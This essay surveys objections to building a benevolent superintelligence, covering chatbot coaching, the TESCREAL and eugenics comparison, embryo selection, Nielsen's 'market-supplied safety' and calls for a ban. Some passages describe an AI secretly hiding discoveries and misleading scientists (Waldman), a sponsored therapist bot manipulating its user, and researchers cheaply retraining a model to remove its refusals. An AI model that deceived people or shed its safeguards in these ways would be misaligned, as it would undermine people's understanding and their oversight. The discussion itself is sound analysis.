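Perry wanted AI that helps people notice choices they could not previously see. She imagined Jimmy, who comes home from an evening with friends and tells his chatbot diary that everything sucks. The chatbot asks what "everything" means and suggests that he may be generalizing from a bad feeling. Jimmy is upset because a girl didn't laugh at his jokes. The chatbot asks for five or six other times when he felt like this, records them and helps him look for what they have in common. Over time Jimmy starts to see "I'm not worth people's time" as the product of a familiar mental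 habit, and the thought affects him much less.

The chatbot gives no advice and has no theory of what is good for humanity. Perry thought people could build it from existing language models, trained partly with the help of therapists, neuroscientists and literary critics. She admitted that making it work would raise plenty of problems.

The most obvious problem is who owns the chatbot. A LessWrong user called the gears to ascension (2023) shared the essay in *"Benevolent [ie, Ruler] AI is a bad idea" and a suggested alternative*. A commenter named Viliam said he would gladly use such a coach if he could trust it, but complained that existing AI therapists report everything to the companies that run them. He imagined a therapist sponsored by Microsoft telling him that Linux was a waste of time and that his distrust of corporations was a teenage rebellion he should have outgrown.

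This is a problem for freedom as well as privacy. Pettit counts manipulating someone's understanding of their options as interference, so a company that could secretly change the questions Jimmy hears would dominate him even if it never changed them. Matthieu Queloz has raised a similar worry about personalised AI advisers. According to *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, a reply to him, he thinks tailoring an adviser to its user and having the two reason together are not enough to keep out bad actors. Jimmy would be safer if he could run the program on his own computer and have someone he trusted inspect it.

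### Who restrains other people's AI

Viliam mainly objected that Perry had not explained what to do about everyone else. Even if 99 per cent of people used AI to understand themselves, existing and would-be dictators could use it to gain power. He added that if a machine could freeze the world under one person's rules, somebody might build it while others refrained.

He also doubted that a final answer had to be oppressive. People could tell the AI to prevent murder and torture and leave them free to decide everything else. But he saw that even this would require the AI to be more powerful than anyone who wanted to murder or torture. On Sparrow's account, that AI would dominate everybody, including people who never wanted to hurt anyone.

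Another commenter, mako yass, suggested that if Perry was right about the value of agency, a truly benevolent ruler would agree with her and immediately hand power to people better able to use it. The gears to ascension replied that if a good ruler would abolish its own position, it seems better never to design a ruler, because most attempts will probably produce a bad one that keeps power. When mako yass doubted that anybody would try to give an AI the character of a dictator, the answer was "....?! yes?!", and mako yass then thought of a specific country.

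The gears to ascension proposed giving everyone a copy of the same AI, making it easy to audit, and letting people link their copies together for mutual defence. This would partly satisfy both Sparrow and Perry, since no single machine would rule and people would still make their own decisions. But the proposal works only if defence is at least as easy as attack. If one person's copy can design a plague faster than everyone else's can produce a cure, somebody has to stop that person in advance. The copies could refuse to help with plagues, but then people would need to agree on who writes the list of refusals and who stops anyone who removes it.

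## The comparison with eugenics (2023 to 2025)

While Sparrow and Perry asked what life would be like under a benevolent superintelligence, other critics traced the wish to build one back to eugenics, the movement that tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children. The charge is serious because many eugenicists were educated people who believed they were acting for everyone's good.

People who draw this comparison may mean that the pursuit of AGI grew out of eugenics, that it resembles eugenics, or that the fate of eugenics shows how a field can give up something it knows how to do. These claims need different evidence. A historian could prove that the pursuit of AGI grew out of eugenics without settling whether anyone today is doing wrong. Someone who sees no resemblance between the two might still hope that superintelligence will become as disreputable as eugenics did.

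### What eugenics was

In *Hereditary Genius* (1869) the English scientist Francis Galton argued that people inherit their natural abilities, and that "judicious marriages" over several generations could produce a highly gifted race. He coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. Positive eugenics encouraged people with supposedly good traits to have more children, and negative eugenics stopped people whom eugenicists considered unfit from having any. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an online history, shows how hopeful eugenics sounded at the time. H. G. Wells wrote about it in utopian terms, and Galton wrote a novel about a utopia where people had to pass tests before having children.

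American states wrote negative eugenics into law. California began compulsory sterilisation in 1909, and Nazi Germany later used California's programme as a model. By the time California repealed its law in 1979, it had sterilised more than 20,000 people whom officials judged "feeble minded", according to a history from the University of Fribourg. Oregon kept its law until 1983.

Nazi crimes discredited the word "eugenics", but after the war many places continued their eugenic policies under other names. The biologist Julian Huxley was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, and at a symposium in 1962 he was still warning that civilisation was making humanity's heredity worse. Criticism of eugenics grew during the 1970s. The society has since changed its name twice and is now the Adelphi Genetics Forum.

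### From Galton to artificial general intelligence

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), a paper in the journal First Monday, Gebru and Torres asked why so many organisations treat AGI as an obvious goal. Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist known for her work on bias in algorithms, and Émile Torres is a philosopher who spent years in the longtermist movement before turning against it. They argued that the values behind the goal come from British and American eugenics. Their acronym stands for seven overlapping movements:

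- Transhumanism holds that people should use technology to enhance themselves until they become something more than human.
- Extropianism was the first organised form of transhumanism, with a libertarian slant.
- Singularitarianism is the belief that an intelligence explosion is coming and will transform everything.
- Cosmism, in its modern form, hopes that posthuman minds will spread through space and remake the universe.
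- Rationalism is the movement around the forum LessWrong, which tries to improve human reasoning.
- Effective altruism uses evidence and calculation to find out how to do the most good.
- Longtermism gives great moral weight to the very large number of people who may live in the far future.

Transhumanism connects the other six to eugenics. Huxley named it in 1957, when he wrote that the human species could "transcend itself". Torres reconstructed the reasoning in a public conversation in 2023, Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence*. If selective breeding can produce the best possible human beings, there seems to be no reason not to go on to create a superior species. The early eugenicists could only have done this over many generations. From the 1970s, genetic engineering raised the prospect of altering people within a single generation, and the transhumanists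 who organised in the late 1980s adopted the new methods. Gebru and Torres call this the second wave of eugenics.

AI is relevant because a superintelligence could help people become posthuman or could itself be a posthuman mind. Ben Goertzel, who co-edited the first book on AGI in 2007, wanted what he called "transhuman AGI". Gebru said she had sensed a connection with eugenics for years, but was surprised by how direct it seemed when she read Goertzel and others for the paper.

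According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary, also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the paper drew on the movements' own writings, journalism about their money and organisations, and histories of eugenics. Much of its case is that the same people appear repeatedly across the movements and AI organisations. Yudkowsky took part in the Extropian movement before he founded the Singularity Institute, which received more than $1.6 million from the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel also backed DeepMind early on and pledged money to OpenAI at its founding. Anthropic raised $704 million within about a year of its founding, including $500 million from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist whom a jury later convicted of fraud.

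Gebru and Torres also argued that the old prejudices survive. Torres's Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* cites a message to the Extropian mailing list in which Bostrom claimed that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Bostrom apologised, but Torres did not think the apology went far enough. Torres also noted that Bostrom's list of threats to humanity's future included the possibility that less intellectually talented people would have more children. One former effective altruist reported that the movement's leaders had tested a scoring system that deducted points from members with an IQ below 120.

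This is good evidence that some influential people in these circles rank human beings by intelligence, but weaker evidence that the ranking produced the goal of AGI. The genealogy fits the Singularity Institute fairly well, since its founder was an Extropian. It fits the argument for an intelligence explosion badly, because Good derived that from a premise about machines designing machines, which doesn't depend on the idea of improving human heredity. The companies also have a simpler motive, which is profit. Torres acknowledged that Microsoft and Google want profit, but argued that it is only part of the explanation.

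The claim that today's systems harm people because of eugenic attitudes has the same problem. OpenAI's contractor paid Kenyan workers as little as $1.32 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. Gebru and Torres were right to object to this, but a company whose leaders held no eugenic views might also hire the cheapest workers it could find.

Gebru and Torres put people who want to stop AGI in the same group as people who want to hurry it along. Yudkowsky expects AGI to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that developing it is a moral duty. Torres thinks the two sides disagree about how likely that outcome is but share a vision of immortal, digital descendants spread across the stars. Yudkowsky would welcome a superintelligence that he knew to be aligned, whereas Gebru and Torres object to the goal itself.

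### A machine with no defined job

The paper's recommendation depends very little on this history. Gebru and Torres wanted researchers to build "well-scoped" systems, which have a defined task, and to stop trying to build one that can do everything. They argued that nobody can properly test a machine for safety without knowing what it is for.

Suppose a hospital buys a program that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Its engineers can list the kinds of image it will receive, measure how often it misses the disease, check whether it does so more often in women or children, and tell the hospital when not to use it. If a program is supposed to answer any question for anyone, nobody can list the kinds of input it will receive. In 2022 Meta released Galactica, a model advertised as able to summarise papers, solve mathematical problems and more. Within three days users had made it produce authoritative-sounding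 nonsense on subjects including crushed glass and antisemitism, and Meta withdrew the demonstration.

A developer could reply that a general system can still pass a separate test for each use. A hospital could test a chatbot on X-ray reports and forbid staff to use it for anything else. This would answer much of the objection if developers sold general systems only for tested uses, but they mostly offer them to the public for almost any purpose.

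The argument applies most strongly to a sovereign, which would have the widest possible scope and would meet situations that nobody had imagined. Karnofsky, who belongs to the effective altruist community that Gebru and Torres criticise, made nearly the same point in 2012 when he objected to relying on a theory that nobody could test first. A Task AGI would not satisfy Gebru and Torres either, because it would still have general abilities and would be built to do something that no existing machine can do.

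### Whether origins matter

Critics mostly attacked the paper's genealogy. *Against TESCREALISM*, a blog post, objects that a movement does not inherit guilt from everyone who influenced it, any more than a person becomes a eugenicist because a great-great-grandfather was one. It adds that the philosopher John Rawls supported eugenics, and that nobody discards his theory of justice for that reason. It also objects that anyone can discredit an idea by grouping it with worse ones. An enemy of democracy, for instance, could invent a category called "Demotism" that contains democracy, fascism and communism, then cite the number of people Demotists have killed.

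An idea's origins do not settle whether it is true or useful. Galton, for example, worked out the statistical concepts of correlation and regression while studying heredity, and researchers now use them to detect discrimination by algorithms.

But knowing where an idea came from can help people see where to look for mistakes. If a community inherited the assumption that intelligence is a single quantity that makes some minds worth more than others, its members may never have examined it. They might then too readily assume that a more intelligent machine should take decisions away from less intelligent people. Good's definition does not require the assumption, because a machine that beats every human at every intellectual activity is ahead however one weighs the activities, and this does not imply anything about whose life is worth more. CEV does not require it either, since it gives clever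 people no extra weight.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, Brennan took a more sympathetic view of the acronym. Andreessen and Yudkowsky, Brennan argued, both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligences descended from humanity can and should spread to the stars. Outsiders who don't know this will find the argument between them hard to follow. Brennan compared them to Republicans and Democrats, who both believe in elections and free speech but don't bother to say so, though someone explaining American politics to a medieval peasant would have to. Brennan complained that Torres confuses the assumptions behind a conversation with the beliefs of everyone who takes part in it. Many effective altruists, for example, worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

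Brennan also asked what Torres would do instead. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, but criticised Yudkowsky for proposing a treaty that would allow military strikes on countries that break it. Brennan could not see how anyone would enforce Torres's moratorium without the threat of force. This is a fair question for anyone who wants a ban, and criticising Yudkowsky's answer does not resolve it. Torres has also called for people "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation". Brennan replied that half of all children used to die before the age of 15, and that premature babies depend on machines to survive. That is a strong argument against a general halt, but someone can reject a general halt and still think superintelligence is a bad idea.

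James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the neuroscience researcher Eli Sennesh object to the acronym TESCREAL from the left in their essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. On Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025), they discussed the limits of "bourgeois futurism" and what an alternative would be. If socialists can also want a transhuman future, wanting one does not commit anyone to the politics of Thiel or Andreessen. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the critics an acronym and a genealogy of their own.

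### A few people choosing for everyone

The people who build AGI might be doing something similar to eugenics, even if AGI owes nothing to Galton. A eugenicist decides which kinds of people should exist in future, and the designer of a superintelligence may decide which kinds of minds will exist and which will have power. Both aim to benefit people they have not consulted. Dai made a related complaint about MIRI in 2025, writing that most of the world would not have trusted such a small group if people had known about the plan.

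C. S. Lewis gave the classic statement of this worry in his 1943 lectures, *The Abolition of Man*. He argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is some people's power over others. If one generation could use eugenics and scientific education to make its descendants into whatever it pleased, later generations would be weaker than their ancestors, because they would have to live as someone else had designed them. Lewis expected a few hundred planners, whom he called the Conditioners, to end up ruling billions.

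He did not think good intentions would help. The Conditioners would treat morality as one more thing to redesign, so it could not guide them. They would have only their own impulses to follow, and later generations would inherit the result.

Yudkowsky's partial answer was CEV, which would start from the wishes of living people rather than the programmers' values. A follower of Lewis might reply that later generations would still grow up in a world the AI had shaped.

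The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed Lewis's argument in his 2024 essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*. He took the danger of tyranny over the future seriously, but he disagreed that only people who believe in an objective moral law can avoid it. He argued that someone who regards human values as a product of nature can still care about other people's freedom and refuse to manipulate them. He also thought that people alive today cannot avoid influencing the future. Parents, for example, shape their children's values whatever they do, but most people can tell the difference between bringing up a child and brainwashing one.

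Carlsmith's point weakens Lewis's claim that all such planning must end in tyranny, but it is less useful for deciding whether a particular plan would. A child has a temperament that parents can respect or override, and eventually grows up and can argue with them. When engineers create a new kind of mind, they also choose much of its temperament, so it is harder to say what respecting that temperament would mean.

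The comparison also has limits. Eugenicists irreversibly injured particular people, against their will, because they thought those people inferior. A Friendly AI project does not single out anyone to injure, and under CEV a woman whom California had sterilised would count as much as the doctor who sterilised her. Transhumanists make a similar distinction when they defend "liberal" eugenics, in which parents choose whether to enhance their children and the state compels nobody. Torres doubts that this would stay voluntary in practice. It might not if, for example, most parents in a town enhanced their children and the schools began to teach at a pace only those children could follow.

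However, a Friendly Singularity looks worse than liberal eugenics in terms of consent. A couple who choose an embryo affect their own child, and their neighbours remain free to choose differently. A sovereign superintelligence would affect everyone at once, including people who had refused.

### Whether a field can give something up

The history of eugenics also offers some encouragement to people who want to stop superintelligence. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter argued that society had paused other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects, and a note gave four examples: human cloning, changes to human DNA that children inherit, gain-of-function research (which can make viruses more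 dangerous to study them) and eugenics.

The letter asked for a pause, not a permanent renunciation. Among its examples, human cloning is the best precedent for renunciation. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, many countries banned the cloning of people, and nobody has credibly shown that a cloned child exists. Gain-of-function research is a weaker one, since the United States stopped funding some of it in 2014 but lifted the restriction three years later.

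The restraint partly failed with inherited changes to DNA. The organisers of an international summit in 2015 agreed that it would be irresponsible to create genetically modified children without knowing that it was safe. In November 2018 it emerged that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had edited embryos and that two girls had been born. MIT Technology Review's *CRISPR experts are calling for a global moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019) reported that leading figures in the field then asked for a worldwide moratorium, although by then other groups were pursuing the same technology. The scientists behind the next summit had instead said that it was time to define a responsible path towards clinical trials.

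Another precedent comes from 1974, when a group of biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain genetic engineering experiments. Genetic Literacy Project's *In 1974, genetic engineers called for a moratorium on potentially dangerous technology* (2023) calls the biologists' appeal the first of its kind in the history of science and compares it with the AI letter. The biologists stopped, but the following year they met in California, agreed on safety rules and resumed work. Their example therefore supports people who want to wait for proof of safety better than people who think nobody should ever proceed.

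Eugenics is the only case on the list in which a respectable aim became fully taboo. Few people now ask how large a benefit would justify compulsory sterilisation, and most would think badly of someone who did. But the taboo formed only after decades and thousands of victims, and even then sterilisation laws were repealed slowly. If superintelligence is as dangerous as its opponents believe, people will not be able to learn from the first disaster. The eugenics taboo also applies much more strongly to coercion than to technique. Clinics can screen embryos for some inherited diseases with little public outcry.

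These cases count against Vinge's claim that no ban can hold, since people held back for years from things they could have done. However, countries had little to lose by abstaining in any of them. A government that declined to clone people did not fall behind its rivals in trade or war, whereas Vinge expected that a government that gave up AI would. Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter and founded an AI company, xAI, about three months later. A ban on superintelligence might be easier to enforce in one respect, though, because today's leading AI systems need enormous data centres that are hard to hide, while He Jiankui could work with a small team and ordinary laboratory equipment.

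### Raising human intelligence first

The comparisons above use eugenics as an analogy, but some opponents of the race to build Friendly AI wanted to breed cleverer humans instead. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Dai (2025) recalled telling the Singularity Institute in 2004 that it should warn people about unsafe AI and plan for intelligence augmentation, which means raising human intelligence before building superintelligence or in place of it. In about 2011 he proposed more specifically that society invest in cloning or embryo selection to produce many more geniuses, at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann or with an IQ of 180 and above. He also wanted society to try to delay all significant work on AI until these geniuses grew up and could work on the problem.

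Dai did not claim to have invented the idea. Vinge had listed biology among the routes to greater-than-human intelligence in 1993, and Dai, who read him at college, came to expect whole academic disciplines to study which route humanity should take. Dai learned the term "iterated embryo selection" from Carl Shulman, who discussed it in 2009. In this procedure, scientists would create embryos, select those with the most promising genes, grow eggs and sperm from their cells, and combine these to make the next set of embryos. The procedure would replace the judicious marriages of Galton's programme with several generations of selection in a laboratory before any child was born.

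An IQ of 180 is more than five standard deviations above the average. If scores followed the bell curve that far, about one person in 20 million would reach it, or roughly 400 people in the world, though no test can reliably measure scores that high. A programme that produced a thousand such people would more than triple their number. But they would need at least twenty years to grow up, and if the first had been born in 2015, they would be 11 in 2026.

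Yudkowsky had considered putting augmentation first and decided against it. A researcher in the 2025 discussion called this rejection "pretty tepid". He had thought Yudkowsky approved of augmentation and simply happened to be working on Friendly AI. Dai suspected that Yudkowsky's optimism about building Friendly AI had drawn people away from augmentation, though he had no direct evidence. The researcher suggested another cause, which was that people wrongly assumed MIRI was already working on augmentation. Several had told him this over the years.

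A third explanation was the taboo. One participant said that eugenics "makes your grandma gasp and frown", brings no quick benefit to the people who pay for it, and lacks the excitement of a sudden breakthrough. Another agreed that this had put people off but thought it a poor excuse for a community that prided itself on following arguments wherever they led. The history of eugenics, which Gebru and Torres used against AGI, may therefore also have discouraged people from pursuing one alternative to it. By Gebru and Torres's definition, Dai's proposal would be second-wave eugenics, even if every parent took part voluntarily.

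The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raised a more practical objection, in a comment he described as about 75 per cent his honest opinion and 25 per cent devil's advocacy. He wrote that most existing geniuses do not work on Friendly AI, and he thought that geniuses had done more to advance unfriendly AI. To him, the simplest prediction was that more geniuses would speed up every kind of research, and humanity would reach the same disaster sooner.

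Suppose that at the current pace dangerous AI is 20 years away and a solution to alignment is 40 years away. If extra geniuses double the speed of both, dangerous AI arrives in 10 years and the solution in 20, which is still too late. Augmentation would help in this example only if it sped up alignment more than twice as much as it sped up AI.

Byrnes considered several reasons why it might do that. He found no sign that people a little cleverer than today's researchers would see the danger and stop, since intelligence and good judgement about AI risk seemed to him fairly unrelated. Cleverer executives and politicians might make better decisions, but he argued that a few thousand geniuses would not automatically end up in charge, just as millions of people are already cleverer than Donald Trump and none of them is president, and that nobody could produce tens of millions of geniuses in time.

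His model assumes that progress towards superintelligence depends mainly on ideas. If it depends more on chips and electricity, while alignment depends on ideas, geniuses would help alignment more than they would help superintelligence. Byrnes rejected this because he thinks superintelligence needs little computing power. Dai's plan also included a delay to AI work. If governments enforced one, the geniuses could study alignment while dangerous projects were paused. Oliver Habryka said in the same discussion that augmentation now looked like a much better bet than it had at the time, and that an augmentation programme might follow the international ban that MIRI now wants. Byrnes's objection seems right if there is no such ban.

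Byrnes had more sympathy for selecting embryos for personality as well as intelligence, so that the children would be more likely to seek the truth and take risks seriously. The science for this did not exist. In December 2025, he added to his comment that he also doubted parents would use such selection as the plan requires, since they might prefer children who resemble Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Solving that problem would require deciding for the parents what their children should be like. The plan therefore becomes more reliable as the planners gain more control over what the next generation will want, and Lewis thought nobody should have that power.

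## Objections that would stand even if alignment worked (2025 to 2026)

Most critics of the Singularity Institute doubted that anyone could align a superintelligence, or that a small group should hold the power it would bring. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who has also written a book on neural networks, worried about what would happen if alignment succeeded. In his April 2025 talk *ASI existential risk*, he argued that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be dangerous because of the power it gives to whoever uses it. Even an ASI that always did what its users wanted would give them that power.

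### Knowledge that anyone can use

Nielsen imagined a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligence to design a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. An aligned machine would presumably refuse, as chatbots already do with some success. But armies, open-source programmers and people who value truth above caution will not all want a model to refuse the same requests, and the techniques that produce a restricted model also make it cheaper to produce an unrestricted one. Refusals are also easy to remove. A group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent only a few hundred dollars retraining a public language model to give far more help to someone seeking a pandemic virus.

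The cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists. Its leaders made nerve gas in the hope of bringing about the end of the world. They killed dozens of people, and might have killed far more if they had been better at it. Nielsen feared that a superintelligence would give such groups the competence they have usually lacked.

Nielsen thought the problem lay in knowledge itself. Quantum mechanics helped produce semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but it also led to nuclear weapons, and he did not see how people could have had the benefits without the weapons. In his view, any sufficiently deep understanding of nature is "dual use" in this way, so a machine that understood nature far better than people do would uncover dangerous facts alongside useful ones.

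How dangerous it would be to put a superintelligence in many hands depends on what remains to be discovered. In 2019 Bostrom suggested the vulnerable world hypothesis, that some technology might devastate civilisation once people discovered it. Nielsen considered a more extreme version, a "recipe for ruin" so cheap and simple that a small group could use it to end humanity. Nobody knows of one. Nielsen thinks they probably exist, but an acquaintance whose judgement he respects thinks this extremely unlikely, and neither could prove the other wrong. If there are no such recipes, or if defences can keep up with them, a superintelligence in many hands would make crime and war worse but might not end civilisation.

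One of his examples concerns whether a field can give up a technology before it does harm. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of ordinary ones. Some scientists fear that immune systems would fail to recognise them and that they would spread unchecked. In 2024 many of the researchers who had been working towards mirror life explained the danger in the journal Science and publicly abandoned the work. Unlike most people who came to reject eugenics, they did not need a disaster to persuade them. But they were a small group, and no company was about to earn billions from mirror bacteria.

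### Safety that customers pay for

Nielsen's most controversial claim was that much alignment research makes the danger worse. His main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Paul Christiano began developing it in the mid-2010s, partly out of concern about safety. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, had quickly learned to use racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. By contrast, RLHF made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass audience, and ChatGPT's success drew enormous sums into a race towards superintelligence.

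Nielsen called this kind of work "market-supplied safety", meaning safety that companies pay for because it helps them sell things. He returned to the subject in a talk in January 2026. In *Which Future?* (2026), he explained that the market works well when customers suffer the harm quickly and can see what caused it, as with air travel, where deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of about 50 in 50 years. It works badly when the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, or falls on other people, as with air pollution. He expected many of the harms from superintelligence to be the kind that the market handles badly.

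Nielsen wanted aligned systems, though some readers of his first talk took him to mean that nobody should align AI. In a postscript, he compared alignment to arm strength in swimming. A swimmer who wants to reach the Olympics probably needs stronger arms, but one who thinks only about arm strength will end up with big biceps and swim badly. He thought companies would nearly always pay for aligned systems, so people who cared about safety should work on governance, on defences outside the companies, or on slowing AI down. He feared that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had made human extinction more likely, and said he desperately hoped he was wrong.

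These two claims are hard to reconcile. If the market will always supply people to do alignment work, a researcher who turns down a job at OpenAI delays nothing, because someone else will take it. A researcher who accepts wastes a chance to do something more useful, but hardly increases the danger. Nielsen's stronger accusation applies to people who did the work well before anyone else would have. RLHF may be an example, though companies that had seen what happened to Tay had good reason to look for something similar.

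Steven Byrnes, who works at the same institute as Nielsen, argued that alignment really is the goal if events are leading towards a singleton, a single AI or organisation that gains lasting control of the world. Almost everything would then depend on the singleton's aims. Nielsen answered that alignment would still be only one part of making superintelligence safe, and a part that was already well supplied. He thought work on it had probably made a singleton less likely while bringing superintelligence closer, but admitted the issue was very complicated.

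Byrnes's objection shows a limit of Nielsen's argument. Nielsen conceded that other parties would build their own superintelligences unless one organisation achieved "totalitarian dominance". The first Friendly AI plan was meant to achieve something like that dominance, though on behalf of everyone. A sovereign carrying out CEV could keep recipes for ruin away from anyone who would use them. Nielsen's argument is therefore much stronger against today's companies, which sell access to AI to millions of people, than against the 2004 plan.

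### Safe matches

In the 2026 talk, Nielsen compared building an aligned AI to making matches "safe". Safety matches prevent some accidents, but they do not stop an arsonist. Most protection from fire comes from building codes, less flammable materials, alarms and fire brigades. In 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on these defences and still lost about $55 billion to fire.

Nielsen called this kind of protection "external alignment". It is slower and more expensive than work on the AI itself, and it earns companies much less. Protection against engineered viruses might include wearable devices that detect a new pathogen and help the body respond, or buildings with the air handling of a secure laboratory. Nielsen admitted that these ideas were speculative and that nobody had a convincing programme for the whole problem. He also doubted that raising human intelligence would help,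 since cleverer people would discover dangerous things faster too.

He restated the alignment problem as how a civilisation can stay safe enough to flourish while preserving humane values. People would have to solve this problem repeatedly, because each new technology could bring new threats. Even superintelligences that had replaced humanity would have to worry about their own successors. If he is right, there can be no Friendly Singularity in the sense of a single event that solves the problem permanently.

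External alignment has its own danger. Nielsen noted that surveillance plays a large part in most areas where people have made the world safer, and that it gives the watchers power over the people they watch. He wanted systems that enforce limits on both the watchers and the watched, for example by letting a company check DNA orders for dangerous sequences without seeing the customer's other secrets. He did not think people yet knew how to do this at the scale required.

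Alternatively, the superintelligence itself could provide the protection. A reader of the 2025 talk suggested that developers might align it to a principle such as not developing technology faster than human institutions can manage it. Scientists foresaw the nuclear chain reaction years before anyone built a bomb, so a superintelligence ought to foresee such dangers.

Steve Waldman, who writes the blog Interfluidity, replied to the 2025 talk in *Alignment is confinement*. He first asked which humans the machine would be aligned with, since people's interests conflict and serving one faction might mean killing another. He then supposed that people could agree on a definition of welfare that included avoiding mass death. In that case, the machine would have a reason to hide any discovery that people might use to kill one another, and perhaps to mislead scientists who were getting close to the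 same discovery.

People would resent this if they found out, and a machine with a broad idea of welfare would count their resentment as a loss, so it would make sure they did not find out. Waldman compared the machine to a parent who loses games to a child on purpose. People would believe they were making progress by their own efforts when they had in fact become the machine's pets.

Waldman reaches Sparrow's conclusion for a different reason. Sparrow objected to the machine having unchecked power, even if it never used that power, while Waldman argued that a machine protecting people from dangerous knowledge would have to use its power constantly and in secret. His argument is weaker if few discoveries are dangerous, because an effective guardian would then have less need to act as he describes. A machine that openly withheld instructions for making three kinds of pathogen would not need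 to deceive anyone about the rest of science, and most people already accept that governments keep nuclear weapon designs secret.

### The climber and the chalk

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) gave a more formal structure to the suspicion that safety work can backfire. They imagined watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would let her climb higher before she falls, so it is kinder to refuse it and let her break a few bones now.

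Their argument about AI, which appeared in the journal Philosophical Studies in 2025, has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly happen at some point. (They suggest counting as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the outcome to be.
3. People should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if they provide safety measures than if they do not.
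4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not provide safety measures. The paper presents this conclusion as a challenge to defenders of AI safety to say which premise they reject, not as settled advice.

Suppose a failure in the first year would kill 10,000 people, and the toll grows tenfold each year as AI becomes more powerful. Without safety measures, the first failure happens in the first year. Safety measures delay it until the fourth year, when it kills 10 million people.

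Someone who rejects the first premise thinks that safety can improve fast enough to prevent the failure. In the example, safety measures would need a better than 99.9 per cent chance of preventing it, since even a 0.1 per cent chance of losing 10 million people is an expected loss of 10,000. Cappelen and colleagues doubted that anyone could achieve such reliability, because safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, and because near-perfect safety needs precise control, whereas a powerful system can do damage at random. If AI helped with safety, its protective and destructive abilities might stay balanced on average, but one bad fluctuation would be enough to cause the failure.

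Rejecting the second premise means expecting people to limit the damage when a failure comes. The paper compares this to fixing handles to a cliff, which help a climber go higher but also give her something to grab if she falls. If similar safeguards kept the death toll at 10,000 however powerful AI became, delaying a failure would do no harm. The paper calls this unlikely for AI, because undoing damage is usually harder than causing it, and nobody can undo a death.

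A simpler objection applies to the third premise. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI Safety*, one reader pointed out that Yudkowsky's main proposed safety measure was to halt development. A halt keeps the climber near the ground, so the first fall is shorter. The argument therefore counts against measures that make further progress possible, which Nielsen also complained about, but it gives no reason to oppose a ban. Cappelen and colleagues listed a ban on some kinds of AI research among the policies their conclusion might support.

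The argument also considers mainly the first failure. If companies rebuild after a disaster in the first year and suffer another in each of the next three years, the total toll is about 11.1 million. That is worse than the 10 million who die when safety measures delay the first failure until the fourth year. The paper discusses a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village, a town and a city. Saving the village makes the first attack deadlier, but one should clearly still save it. The paper replies that AI disasters are less predictable than these attacks, and that a small early disaster might lead people to prevent a larger one. The argument therefore depends on the first disaster stopping or at least slowing AI development, but companies with competitors may not stop.

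The argument applies to alignment that works until the system is very powerful and then fails. If alignment worked forever, the first premise would be false. Two of the people who made the argument later defended their doubts that alignment could do better than this. In a 2025 reply to critics in the journal Philosophy of AI, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne addressed what they call the alignment survival story, in which AI becomes extremely powerful and spares humanity because people have aligned it. They objected, among other things, that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones.

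### A prohibition with two conditions

By this time MIRI, which had set out to build a Friendly AI, wanted nobody to build one. In 2023 it put policy and public communication ahead of research, and began working for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Habryka described such a ban as a pivotal act, although MIRI had once thought that only an aligned AGI could carry out a pivotal act.

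In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. It argues that superintelligence would lead to human extinction, whoever built it, if the builders used anything like present techniques with anything like the present understanding of AI. Developers train these systems rather than writing their goals by hand, so they cannot reliably choose those goals. The thesis is conditional, although the title sounds like a taboo. Yudkowsky and Soares would have to reconsider it if someone came to understand AI far better.

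The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* followed a month later, on 22 October (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and there is "strong public buy-in". Unlike the pause the institute requested in March 2023, the prohibition has no end date.

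The first signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and five Nobel laureates. People who agree on very little else also signed, such as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. So did an adviser to the Pope on AI and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatures and called this the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. By late July 2026 the letter had 71,390 signatures.

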